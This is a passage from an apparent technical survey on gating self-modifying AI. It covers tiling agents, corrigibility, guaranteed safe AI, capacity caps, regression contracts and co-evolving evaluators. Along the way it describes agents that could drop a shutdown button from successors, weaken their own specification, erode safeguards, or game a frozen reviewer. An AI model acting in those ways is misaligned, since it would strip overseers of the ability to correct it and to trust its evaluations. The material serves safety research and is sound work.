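and a version with $V=0$ has to do the task itself. A version with $V=1$ can therefore rely on its successor, one with $V=2$ can rely on that version, and so on back to the start. The inequality has to be strict. "No worse than" allows equality, and a system that may keep $V$ the same can put the task off for ever. The descending theories $T_5,T_4,\dots,T_0$ have a limit of this kind built in, because an agent that can't trust any successor has to press the button itself.

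A comment on the LessWrong post *Tiling Agents with Transfinite Parametric Polymorphism* describes a system that can handle tasks an agent must finish eventually, even if it sets the deadline later. The system uses ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is $\omega$, and any step down from $\omega$ leads to a whole number. An agent that starts at $\omega+3$ can pass the task on three times before it reaches $\omega$. On the next step it has to pick a whole number, perhaps a million, and count down from there. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so some agent eventually does the task, though nobody can tell in advance how long it will take.

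An agent that values prompt action doesn't need a separate deadline. If pressing the button at step $k$ is worth $2^{-k}$, then pressing it at step 0 is worth 1 and leaving it to any successor is worth at most $\tfrac12$. Discounting changes the goal, though, and suits only tasks that actually lose value with delay.

### A billion rewrites

Since proof causes so much difficulty, one might ask why an agent should insist on it. Yudkowsky's answer starts from an AI that rewrites itself a billion times. If each rewrite has an independent chance $d$ of ruining the system, the chance that it survives them all is

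$$(1-d)^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}.$$

With $d$ at one in a million, the chance of survival is about $e^{-1000}$, effectively zero. For a 95% chance, $d$ can be no more than about 5 in 100 billion. By the rule for clean records given earlier, demonstrating this through testing would take about 60 billion runs without a failure for every rewrite.

Proofs can avoid this because their chances of failure are not independent. If all the proofs start from the same axioms and go through the same checker, they are mostly right or wrong together. Let $c$ be the chance that something they share is wrong, such as an axiom about the hardware. Let $h$ be the chance that a random fault makes the checker accept an invalid proof on a single occasion. By the union bound, the chance of any failure in $n$ rewrites is at most

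$$c+nh .$$

Repeating each check on separate hardware can make $h$ extremely small. Although $c$ doesn't grow with the number of rewrites, it may be large from the start. An error in the axioms about what the system should do would affect all billion versions, much like the controller's mistake on case 9.

People who work on the Löbian obstacle start from a system that requires a proof of safety for every proposed modification. Such a system would reject some safe modifications that nobody could prove safe, but this seems a minor drawback and is not what worries them. Their difficulty is with a modification that changes how the system accepts later ones, because a proof of its safety has to cover conclusions the successor hasn't reached yet.

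The obstacle is much less serious if the gate never changes. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that requiring proofs for a program's changes to itself makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, favours assuming some "fixed meta level" above an AI that can otherwise become very powerful. People would then have to trust the fixed part, but no version would have to trust its successor's judgement about what to accept. However, the system could never improve the fixed part, even if it found a mistake there.

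Another reply is that proof may be unnecessary, since a human mind running on a computer could perhaps modify itself safely many times by ordinary careful reasoning. Fallenstein answered that such a mind would either fail or think very hard about how much confidence each change required, and so would not make a billion changes. That is reasonable, but it shows how much the argument depends on the number of changes. If each change has a one in 100,000 chance of causing disaster, a system has a 99% chance of surviving a thousand of them. A statistical gate with a shared error budget, like that of Wu and colleagues, can also limit the total risk without proofs.

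### Agents that maximise expected utility

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that agents who reason probabilistically would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) offers some results of that kind, described there as mathematical sketches. By its definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them.

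Ordinary expected-utility agents can fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$10. On tails, it pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that pays expects to gain $\tfrac12\times100-\tfrac12\times10=45$ dollars. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, because paying now only loses it \$10. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

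Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent evaluates its actions using the beliefs it had before observing anything, so it pays the \$10. The version called UDT 1.1 chooses a policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation, whereas UDT 1.0 chooses only the action for its current observation.

The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 has a one-step proof. Every policy that involves self-modification has an "effective policy", which produces the same outward behaviour without modifying the agent. If the environment rewards only outward behaviour, the effective policy is just as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation and so never has to rely on a later decision it can't foresee.

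UDT 1.0 does have to rely on later decisions, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose twice between a red and a green button, with no memory of its first choice. It gets \$10 for choosing green both times, \$5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is told which choice it is making and believes that it probably chooses red on the other occasion, it will choose red now, and it might do better by rewriting itself. One of the paper's theorems assumes that such situations don't arise, which the authors call a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption.

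Their third theorem requires the agent to reason about its own decisions. Let $U(a,a')$ be the expected utility of doing $a$ now and $a'$ on some other occasion. Let $U(a)$ be the expected utility of doing $a$ now and leaving the other choice to the agent's usual rule. Suppose the agent considers an action $m$ that would force its choice on the other occasion to be $f$, and let $\hat m$ be an action that looks the same as $m$ but modifies nothing. The proof then runs:

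$$U(m)=U(\hat m,f)\ \le\ \max_{a,a'}U(a,a')\ \le\ \max_a U(a,a^{*})=\max_a U(a),$$

where $a$ ranges over actions that don't modify the agent, and $a^{*}$ means "whichever action turns out to belong to the best pair".

- The first equality is a fairness assumption: forcing $f$ is worth the same as choosing $f$ freely.
- The first inequality holds because no pair can be better than the best pair.
- The second inequality is an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent expects to do at least as well with "whichever action is best" as with the best action it can now identify.
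- The last equality needs two assumptions. The agent must be certain that it follows the UDT 1.0 rule, and that the action this rule picks is also the one that belongs to the best pair.

So the agent never does strictly better by modifying itself than by taking the best action that leaves it unchanged. It only needs to know how it will decide on the other occasion, not what it will do.

The assumptions are strong. Demski and colleagues compare one of them, Faith in Joint Argmax, to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Another is that each modification forces only one choice on one occasion, and that choice can't itself be a self-modification. This excludes the case that makes successors hard to trust, in which a rewrite changes how the agent will handle further rewrites. Demski and colleagues expect that this limit could be relaxed a good deal but not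 removed, partly because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

The result is also relative to the agent's own beliefs and goals. An agent with a harmful utility function would have no more reason to modify itself than one with a good utility function. Because the theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, an indifferent agent might still rewrite itself.

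A more realistic agent would also be uncertain about the results of calculations it hasn't finished. Demski and colleagues suggest building on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or disproving them. The early beliefs of such a system can be almost anything, which is a problem for UDT because it relies on the agent's earliest beliefs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some extra conditions on those beliefs would lead to a better tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

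*Tiling Without Omniscience* examines what happens if Faith in Joint Argmax is only approximately true. Suppose the best pair of actions may look better than the agent's own choice by up to $\varepsilon$. The proof uses this assumption only once, and the steps after it are exact, so the error carries through without growing:

$$U(m)\le \max_a U(a)+\varepsilon .$$

The agent might then prefer to modify itself for an apparent advantage of up to $\varepsilon$. For tiling to hold in the long run, the error has to approach zero uniformly as the agent learns, with one bound for every choice that a modification could affect. Otherwise, however much the agent learned, it might still be badly mistaken about some choice, and a modification could change exactly that choice. Even then, the total error over endless decisions can be infinite, since errors of $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$ approach zero but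 have an infinite sum.

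## Absolute specifications and what they cost

Errors can build up in a chain of comparisons because each accepted version becomes the standard for the next. With an absolute specification, the gate checks every successor against the same condition $S$, so an earlier version's mistakes don't change what $S$ requires.

For the controller, let $S_9(q)$ be the condition $q(9)=a_9$. The original $p_0$ fails it, and so does every successor that refines $p_0$. The successor $q_3$, which repairs case 9 and changes nothing else, passes. The test requires only the current program and the right answer to case 9, so it would expose the mistake as easily after a thousand rewrites as after the first.

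The gate's own mistakes also do less lasting damage. Suppose half of all candidates violate $S$, and the gate accepts 0.1% of those and 90% of the rest. The chance that an accepted version violates $S$ is then

$$\frac{0.5\times0.001}{0.5\times0.001+0.5\times0.9}\approx 0.0011 ,$$

or about one in 900, for the first accepted rewrite and the thousandth alike. There is still a 67% chance that at least one of a thousand accepted versions is bad, so an absolute gate doesn't escape the problem of repeated errors. But the next accepted version again has a one in 900 chance of being bad, whereas under a moving comparison the bad version would have become the baseline. This assumes that a bad version neither proposes worse candidates nor damages the gate, and that it does nothing irreversible while it runs.

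A gate can also apply $S$ to the running program when there is no candidate to compare it with. A comparison only ranks two programs, so it can't show that both should be stopped. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. A self-driving car can't safely switch off on the road, so it would need a trustworthy backup to bring it to a safe state.

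All this assumes that someone can write $S$, that $S$ is right, and that the gate can check it.

### What people can write down

The full specification of the controller is only ten lines long, and nobody has it. Partial specifications are easier. For an agent, someone might require:

- **A resource limit:** on every input, $q$ stops within $T$ steps and uses at most $M$ bytes of memory.
- **Forbidden actions:** no run of $q$ contains an action from a list $F$, such as deleting a backup.
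- **Accepting correction:** once an operator sends a stop signal, $q$ takes at most $k$ more steps and then does nothing.

Checking these three conditions doesn't require knowing the right answer to any request. For the same reason, none of them can be used to tell a useful successor from a useless one. For example, a program that never does anything satisfies all three.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would give if they worked. At level 3, people write formal specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express. At level 6, they do the same for comprehensive safety properties, and a level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest tasks that don't need a complex specification, such as building DNA synthesisers that provably can't make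 certain pathogens and chips that work only in one place or until a certain date.

A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world outside the conversation, so the specification needs a detailed model of that world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

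Specifying a whole system is sometimes easier than specifying its parts. Engineers can define what it means for a car not to hit anything, even though nobody can define correct object recognition for every possible camera image.

### Accepting correction and passing it on

Of the three partial specifications, accepting correction matters most for a self-modifying system, because it lets people repair whatever the other two missed. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. They also require the system to preserve its makers' ability to do this when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

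Let $C_0(q)$ mean that $q$ obeys the stop signal. If a gate outside the system checks $C_0$ for every candidate, nothing more is necessary. But if each version approves its own replacement, the specification also has to cover the replacements it would accept:

$$C(q)\iff C_0(q)\ \text{and every successor that } q \text{ would accept satisfies } C .$$

Soares and co-authors looked for a utility function that would give an agent the right incentives about a shutdown button. One proposal, utility indifference, compensates the agent when someone presses the button, so that it expects the same utility as if it had carried on. The agent then has no reason to prevent or cause the press, but it also has no reason to build a working button into its successor. It prefers to leave the button out if including it would cut the successor's output by even 1%. None of the proposals in the paper met all the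 requirements. Shutting down when the button is pressed is easy to describe, but it is hard to design an agent that will pass that behaviour on to its successor.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of research programmes built on absolute specifications. Each has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and should, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

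Proponents of absolute specifications argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance for dangerous systems, because testers may miss a failure and someone could plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. Developers also have to repeat a thorough set of evaluations for every new system. Once satisfactory specifications and scalable verification methods exist, checking each new system should take much less work. This would help a system that rewrites itself every day more than a model that a company replaces twice a year.

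The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, and the verifier has proved that the system meets its specification in the model, then the chance that it does so in reality is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, this falls to about 37% after 10,000 steps. A fixed specification keeps the standard from decaying over many rewrites, but confidence in a single unchanged version can still decay the longer it runs.

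Critics mostly attack the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson argues that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get models and data about starting conditions accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but thinks it can't replace work on AI safety and that verified tools couldn't compete with generally capable AI.

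Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of this. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and it can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, so that the guarantee must hold in every case. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument seems weaker, because a dangerous plan needs accurate predictions only about its own steps, whereas a guarantee has to cover every action the system might take. The predictions might also exist only inside a network that nobody can interpret.

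The approach gained some official standing in 2025, when *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, though it notes that the world models are still hard to build. One method it lists converts what a network has learned into verified code, so the system can use only knowledge that can be expressed as code. A physicist, for example, can usually write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise a face.

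Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) raise a logical objection in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that always matches or exceeds human capability. They conclude that safety, trust and AGI are incompatible under these definitions.

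A variant of the contrary program from the proof about gates shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose a system always replies "halts", "never halts" or "don't know" when asked whether a program halts. Let $r$ be a program that queries the system about $r$ itself, loops forever if the reply is "halts", and stops otherwise. A safe system can't reply "halts" or "never halts", because either reply would be false. It has to reply "don't know", so $r$ stops. A person who trusts the system can therefore work out that $r$ halts, even though the system can't safely give that answer.

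The conflict depends on very strict definitions. A useful system could be worse than people at puzzles about itself, and a specification could forbid particular actions without forbidding every false claim.

As of October 2026, researchers had little evidence about how well constraints survive when a system revises its own method of improvement. Pu and colleagues found that evaluations of such systems mostly measure capability gains, and seldom test in the same experiment whether constraints survive and human intervention works. They also warn that changing the method of improvement may invalidate earlier verification.

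The two sides disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified tools, and Dalrymple and colleagues want guaranteed safe AI to be one part of a portfolio in which partial successes count. They still disagree about whether anyone can extend the method from narrow properties to a comprehensive specification for a general-purpose system. The method's advocates have described how that might work but have not demonstrated it.

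### Mistakes in the specification

If the people in charge of the controller wrote the specification themselves, they would probably put $p_0(9)$ where $a_9$ should be. The gate would then reject $q_3$ and every other repair of case 9. The mistake would last just as long as one inherited from the predecessor, even though the gate never evaluated $p_0$.

Learning the specification from data may not help. If the data came from $p_0$'s years of service, they would contain the same wrong answer. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most kinds of data don't determine a unique reward function, even with infinite data.

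A specification can also fail because it leaves something out. Suppose a rule meant to protect files forbids the delete command, and an editor is trying to make an agent run faster. If overwriting a file with blanks is quicker than archiving it, the editor may discover this, and every later version could destroy files without breaking the rule. The rule might have worked well until the editor started searching. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. For a related reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, because the system then gains nothing by optimizing further.

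A mistake in a written specification is at least easier to find than one in a program's behaviour, because regulators and outside experts can read the specification and argue about it. AI systems could also look for cases where two proposed specifications conflict. If two people drafted the controller's specification separately and only one repeated the mistake, the comparison would reveal case 9. After correcting the text, someone could recheck the running version at once.

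If the system can revise its own specification, it can pass by making the specification easier to meet. Pu and colleagues therefore say that changes to behavioural requirements need authorisation and an evaluation of their effects.

### Limits on checking

Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute, meaning a property that some programs have and others don't. The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose that $S$ depends only on a program's behaviour, that some program $g$ satisfies $S$, and that a program that never answers does not. For any program $r$, let $q$ be the program that runs $r$, ignores the result, and then behaves like $g$.

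- If $r$ halts, $q$ behaves like $g$ and satisfies $S$.
- If $r$ runs for ever, $q$ never answers and fails $S$.

A gate that always decided $S$ correctly would therefore decide, for every $r$, whether $r$ halts, which no algorithm can do. If a program that never answers satisfies $S$, as it does when $S$ only forbids certain answers, the same argument works with a program $g$ that violates $S$.

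Deciding whether a single program meets a condition is, in general, no easier than deciding whether a relation holds between two programs. In both cases, a gate can require a proof instead. The proof may be very hard to find, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check it.

Some partial specifications can be enforced without deciding anything about $q$. An operating system can stop any program after $T$ steps, and a monitor can block a forbidden action before it happens. The program and monitor together satisfy the condition whatever $q$ contains, provided that $q$ can't change the monitor and the monitor recognises every forbidden action. This works for resource limits and many prohibitions, but not for a requirement to give the right answer, because blocking a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one.

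### When every step is an improvement and the system stops learning

A system may need limits even if it never does anything forbidden. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that a system can make a series of provable improvements and lose its guarantee of learning from data. Their remedy is the cap on capacity mentioned earlier. Their paper, *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, is an earlier version of *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

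A learning system picks a predictor from some class of functions. One measure of the class's capacity is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes above this threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label one number either way but can't label a low number "yes" and a higher one "no". Some fixed number of training examples is enough for reliable learning on every data distribution if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

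Suppose a system makes any rewrite that it can prove will immediately raise its utility, which rewards fitting the data it has and adds a small bonus for capacity. If there is always an edit that raises capacity by at least one and still fits the data, the system can prove that each such edit is an improvement, so it keeps rewriting itself indefinitely. Its utility rises with every edit, but the number of examples it needs to learn reliably grows without limit. The bonus makes this certain, but Wang and colleagues point out that the same unlimited growth can occur without a bonus if nothing caps the system's capacity.

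Let $\mathcal G$ be the union of all the classes that the system could reach by its own rule for accepting rewrites. In the current version of the paper, the theorem is that distribution-free learning survives if and only if

$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal G)\le K<\infty .$$

The earlier version stated the limit for each class separately, though its proof assumed one fixed family that contained them all. Separate limits are not enough. If every possible function is in a class of its own, each class has a VC dimension of zero, but a system that can move between classes can end up with any function, including one that has merely memorised its data. An absolute condition on each version can therefore also fail, so the limit has to apply to the whole set within which the versions can move.

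The gate that Wang and colleagues propose uses a family $\mathcal G_K$, with VC dimension at most $K$, which someone fixes before seeing the validation data. Let $E(h)$ be the true error rate of a predictor $h$ and $\hat E(h)$ its error rate on those data. With high probability, the two differ by at most $e$ for *every* predictor in $\mathcal G_K$ at once. The gate accepts a new predictor only if it belongs to $\mathcal G_K$ and

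$$\hat E(h_{\text{new}})\le\hat E(h_{\text{old}})-(2e+\tau).$$

It follows that

$$E(h_{\text{new}})\le\hat E(h_{\text{new}})+e\le\hat E(h_{\text{old}})-e-\tau\le E(h_{\text{old}})-\tau ,$$

so each accepted rewrite lowers the true error rate by at least $\tau$.

Because $e$ covers the whole family in advance, the chance of a mistake doesn't grow with the number of rewrites, and the gate can reuse the same validation data. The shared error budget of Wu and colleagues required fresh evidence and a stricter test for each attempt. But a large family needs a great many validation examples at the start, because $e$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{K/n}$ for $n$ examples.

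In a small experiment in the earlier version, a system with 150 training examples and 60 validation examples tried polynomials of increasing degree, up to 30. The test error was 0.350 with this gate and 0.409 with a rule that accepted any increase in capacity that didn't raise the training error. Since 35% of the labels were flipped at random, about 0.35 is the lowest error one could expect.

The result is weak evidence about the cap itself, because the second rule also ignored the validation data. The cap was 31, so it never excluded anything if the researchers counted capacity as the degree plus one. They also set the constant in the formula for $e$ to 0.10, which makes $e$ about 0.075. With a constant of 1, $e$ would be about 0.75, and passing the gate would require an improvement of more than 100 percentage points. The current version of the paper contains no experiments.

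The theorem assumes that the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that training finds the best fit within a class, and that the system changes one kind of component at a time. It concerns a worst-case guarantee, and large neural networks often learn well without one. Wang and colleagues reply that this might not continue over hundreds of edits, which is plausible but goes beyond what they tested. They allow the cap to rise as more data arrive, but each amount of data then has a separate guarantee. The system must also be unable to edit the gate, except in ways that preserve the cap.

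### Freezing the original

The comparison with one fixed version, which Feng and colleagues tested for medical software, is also an absolute specification. Once $p_0$ can no longer change, we can define

$$S_{p_0}(q)\;:\Longleftrightarrow\;R(p_0,q),$$

which is a condition on $q$ alone. The frozen program plays the same part as the list of answers $a_1,\dots,a_{10}$, except that its ninth answer is wrong and its tenth is missing. Conversely, any absolute specification $S(q)$ can be written as a relation $R(p,q)$ that ignores $p$. The number of programs in the formula therefore matters less than whether accepting a rewrite changes the standard for the next one.

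Dalrymple and colleagues use a frozen program this way in an example where an AI system translates C code into Rust. The specification requires the translation to be equivalent to the source program and free of certain kinds of security flaw. The source stays the same across drafts, so errors can't build up from one to the next, but the equivalence requirement preserves any mistake in the source. In another example, a system replaces old software, and the specification is what the old code was *intended* to do. That would allow case 9 to be repaired, but only if somebody knew the intention.

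A fixed standard can be looser than a moving one. Suppose the controller's gate requires refinement and accepts $q_2$, which adds the right answer to case 10. Under a moving standard, every later version has to keep that answer, but if the standard is fixed at $p_0$, a later version could lose it, because $p_0$ never answered case 10. If the gate allows a margin, the fixed standard becomes the stricter one, because small losses can add up under the moving standard but not under the fixed one.

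## Contracts that combine a fixed floor with a comparison

A fixed baseline can let later improvements slip away, while a moving one lets small losses add up. A gate can use both and add an absolute minimum. For a predecessor $p$, a frozen original $p_0$ and a proposed successor $q$, such a contract has three clauses:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{floor:} && F(q)\\
&\text{comparison:} && M(q)\ge M(p)-\varepsilon\\
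&\text{allowance:} && L(p_0,q)\le A
\end{aligned}$$

$F$ is a partial specification that every version must meet. $M(q)$ is the number of cases on which $q$ matches the gate's answer key, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin for one rewrite. $L(p_0,q)$ is the number of cases on which $p_0$ matches the key and $q$ does not, and the allowance $A$ is the most such cases that the system may ever lose. Because $A$ limits lost answers instead of the drop in total matches, new successes can't make up for the losses.

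### Five rewrites of the controller

To use this contract on the controller, the people in charge need an answer key. Suppose they work out the answer to case 10 and copy $p_0$'s other nine answers, including the mistake on case 9. The original then matches the key on nine cases but is right on only eight. The floor requires the right answers to cases 1 to 3, and the margin and the allowance are one case each.

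An editor now proposes five changes, each to whichever version is running at the time. After the first change, it mostly tries to make the controller faster.

| Round | Proposed version | Matches | Original answers lost | Floor | Comparison | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds the right answer on case 10 | 10 | 0 | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | Faster, but wrong on case 2 | 9 | 1 | **fail** | pass | pass |
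| 3 | Faster, but wrong on cases 8 and 10 | 8 | 1 | pass | **fail** | pass |
| 4 | Faster, but wrong on case 8 | 9 | 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 | Faster still, but wrong on cases 7 and 8 | 8 | 2 | pass | pass | **fail** |

The gate accepts the proposals in rounds 1 and 4, and each of the others fails exactly one clause. Losing case 2 would be acceptable under the other two clauses, but the floor requires that case regardless of any gains elsewhere. In round 3, the loss of case 10 doesn't count against the allowance, because $p_0$ never answered that case, so only the comparison with the current version protects the new ability. The proposal in round 5 is just one case worse than the version it would replace. Without the allowance, the gate would accept it and could keep accepting such losses until little remained beyond the cases in the floor.

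Every version will be right on cases 1 to 3 and on at least seven of the eight cases that $p_0$ got right, however many rewrites follow. Newer abilities have weaker protection, because a system that had gained twenty could lose them one at a time unless the gate also compared each candidate with the best version so far.

The mistake on case 9 passes all three clauses in every round. The contract also discourages repairing it, because the gate counts a repair as the loss of an original answer. Right after round 1, a version that repaired case 9 would pass but use up the whole allowance. After round 4, the gate would reject such a version because the controller has already used the allowance on case 8.

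### Evidence for the separate clauses

The nearest published counterpart is *SAHOO* (2026), which also has three requirements. A measure of goal drift must stay below a threshold, explicit constraints must hold, and the risk of falling back to lower-quality states must be limited. Its floor is softer, because the score for preserving constraints only has to be "near unity" and the drift threshold is learned rather than set in advance.

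Other recent experiments show why one comparison of total scores isn't enough. The usual gate accepts any edit that raises the total validation score. *SAGE* (2026) replaced it with one that also guards against regressions hidden by a higher total. Across five benchmarks and four language models, the regression rate fell in 19 of 20 settings, in one case from 36.5% to zero. The new gate also corrected for lucky scores on small validation sets, so the results don't show how much each safeguard contributed.

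*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) examined 383 proposals that a gate had rejected after rerunning earlier tasks. Of these, 211 fixed the failure they targeted but made some protected behaviour worse. The gate checked at most two protected cases each time, so it may have missed other conflicts. Performance also declined as individually approved rules accumulated. A total allowance is meant to limit this kind of loss.

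A change can satisfy the contract and still remove a backup. Suppose two separate checks each keep the controller right on case 1. Deleting either one changes no answer, so the deletion passes all three clauses, but the floor then depends on a single check. *Masked Erosion* (2026) tested this in 27 self-improvement runs on AppWorld. A greedy gate accepted 48% of proposed deletions, while one that used a paired statistical test accepted 4%. Even at the stricter gate's rates, the chance of having no protection left by the 64th generation was 19%. The stricter gate also accepted a real gain of 7.5 percentage points in only 8% of decisions, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. A floor could instead require both checks, but someone would have to know that both matter.

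### Why some part has to stay fixed

The contract's guarantees hold only while the editor can't change the key, the floor, the two limits or the frozen original. If the system could declare its current version the new original and did so after round 4, the gate would accept the round 5 proposal, because it would have lost only one of the new original's answers. Such resets make the baseline move, though less often than in a comparison with the predecessor, and $m$ of them raise the total permitted loss from $A$ to $(m+1)A$.

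Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that this dependence on something fixed is unavoidable. Modification is an action by one thing on another, so the part that does the modifying must stay unmodified at least while the change takes place. Perrier represents a system's update, the tests by which it tells its own features apart, and its description of itself as linear operators $U$, $D$ and $R$. If an update alters the tests, the order of the operations matters, and the commutator

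$$[U,D]=UD-DU$$

is not zero. A self-description built from those tests then has the same problem. For example, if $R=D^2$,

$$[U,R]=[U,D]\,D+D\,[U,D],$$

so unless these terms happen to cancel, describing the system and then updating it gives a different result from updating it and then describing it. The system can't use its self-description to confirm that it is still the same in the respects that matter.

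That leaves two options. Designers can prevent the update from changing the tests, as Wu and colleagues do with their protected verification layer, but then the system doesn't fully modify itself. Or they can let the update change the tests, but then nothing guarantees that any property survives. Perrier cites an earlier observation that designers of a real Gödel machine would face the same choice, between an endless series of evaluators and one that they declare fixed.

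The algebra is heavily idealised, and a changed self-description isn't necessarily a worse one. The argument also requires a part to stay fixed only during a change, so a system could keep its evaluator fixed while it improves everything else, and then replace the evaluator.

### Evaluators that improve with the agents

Once a self-improving agent passes everything a permanently frozen evaluator can measure, the evaluator no longer distinguishes better versions from worse ones. In a July 2026 account of their work, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere compare such an agent to a student who studies only for one exam. In one of their runs, an agent wrote scientific papers for a reviewer that never changed, and by the end the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, although only half of the human papers in the dataset had been accepted.

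Their system, which they describe in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), lets the evaluator change too. It keeps an archive of workspaces, each containing agents that do tasks, evaluators that grade them, and a "meta-agent" that edits all the code, including its own. Only the software that runs the search and keeps the scores is permanently fixed. The search then works in stages:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which grades every task agent until the next checkpoint.
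2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs graded by people.
3. At the checkpoint, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it has a higher cautious score on the anchor. A tie leaves the current one in place.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and grades old agents again when the search returns to them.

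The cautious score is the 5th percentile of a probability distribution for the evaluator's true accuracy. A rival that is right on 9 of 10 examples scores about 64%, while one that is right on 80 of 100 scores about 73%, so a short lucky run seldom wins. If outdated scores were not erased, they could keep the wrong version on top, as in the archives that Zhang and colleagues studied. The system doubles the interval between checkpoints each time to limit regrading.

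The table compares this system with a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed.

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE programming | Share of 28 new tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot programming | Share of 166 new tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing papers | Average acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Writing proofs | Average grade out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

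The programming gains are two more tasks on DeepSWE and three more on Polyglot, though the Polyglot search also used fewer tokens. The result for papers is stronger. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but the averages without that reviewer are still 25.7% and 42.0%. No human expert judged the papers. The best proof writer needed about four times as much searching as its rival, and one from the same run that needed less searching only matched the rival's 3.73. A hand-built system scored 4.07 and produced more proofs that earned full marks.

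### When the new evaluator is no worse than the old

Replacing an evaluator is itself a rewrite, and it needs a gate. Let $Q(e)$ be evaluator $e$'s true score on the anchor. If the system's estimate for each candidate is within $\eta$ of this score and it picks the one with the highest estimate, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ Q(e_{\text{old}})-2\eta .$$

The estimated accuracy of either the old or the new evaluator may be too high by $\eta$, and the proof allows for an error in each estimate. But the margin problem also applies to the evaluator. With errors of one percentage point in each estimate, twenty replacements could lower the evaluator's accuracy by 40 points.

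The anchor avoids this problem because it is fixed and finite. The system can test each candidate on every example, which reduces $\eta$ to zero. Each replacement must then get at least one more example right than its predecessor, so with 100 equally weighted examples there can be at most 100 replacements, and none lowers the score. The regress ends at the anchor, and every evaluator chosen using the anchor inherits its mistakes.

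For the controller, the answer key is the evaluator. Suppose someone proposes a new key with the right answer to case 9. The correction looks like an error when someone checks it against the old key. They could compare both with a third key, but then someone would have to check the third. They need evidence about case 9 that doesn't come from any of the keys or from $p_0$, such as a measurement of what happens when people act on the answer. Once they correct that entry, $p_0$'s mistake no longer counts as an original answer, and the repair that the gate would have rejected after round 4 counts as a gain.

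An anchor also has to include the kind of case that matters. On DeepSWE, the reviewer's anchor score rose with each of the first three replacements, from 0.03 to 0.22, yet every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the failing patches it saw. The last reviewer, with an anchor score of 0.48, accepted 21% of failing patches but only 35% of passing ones. The best programming agent appeared before that reviewer, so accurate reviewing can hardly explain its success. Most of the accepted edits improved code that the programmer and reviewer shared, which may explain more of that success.

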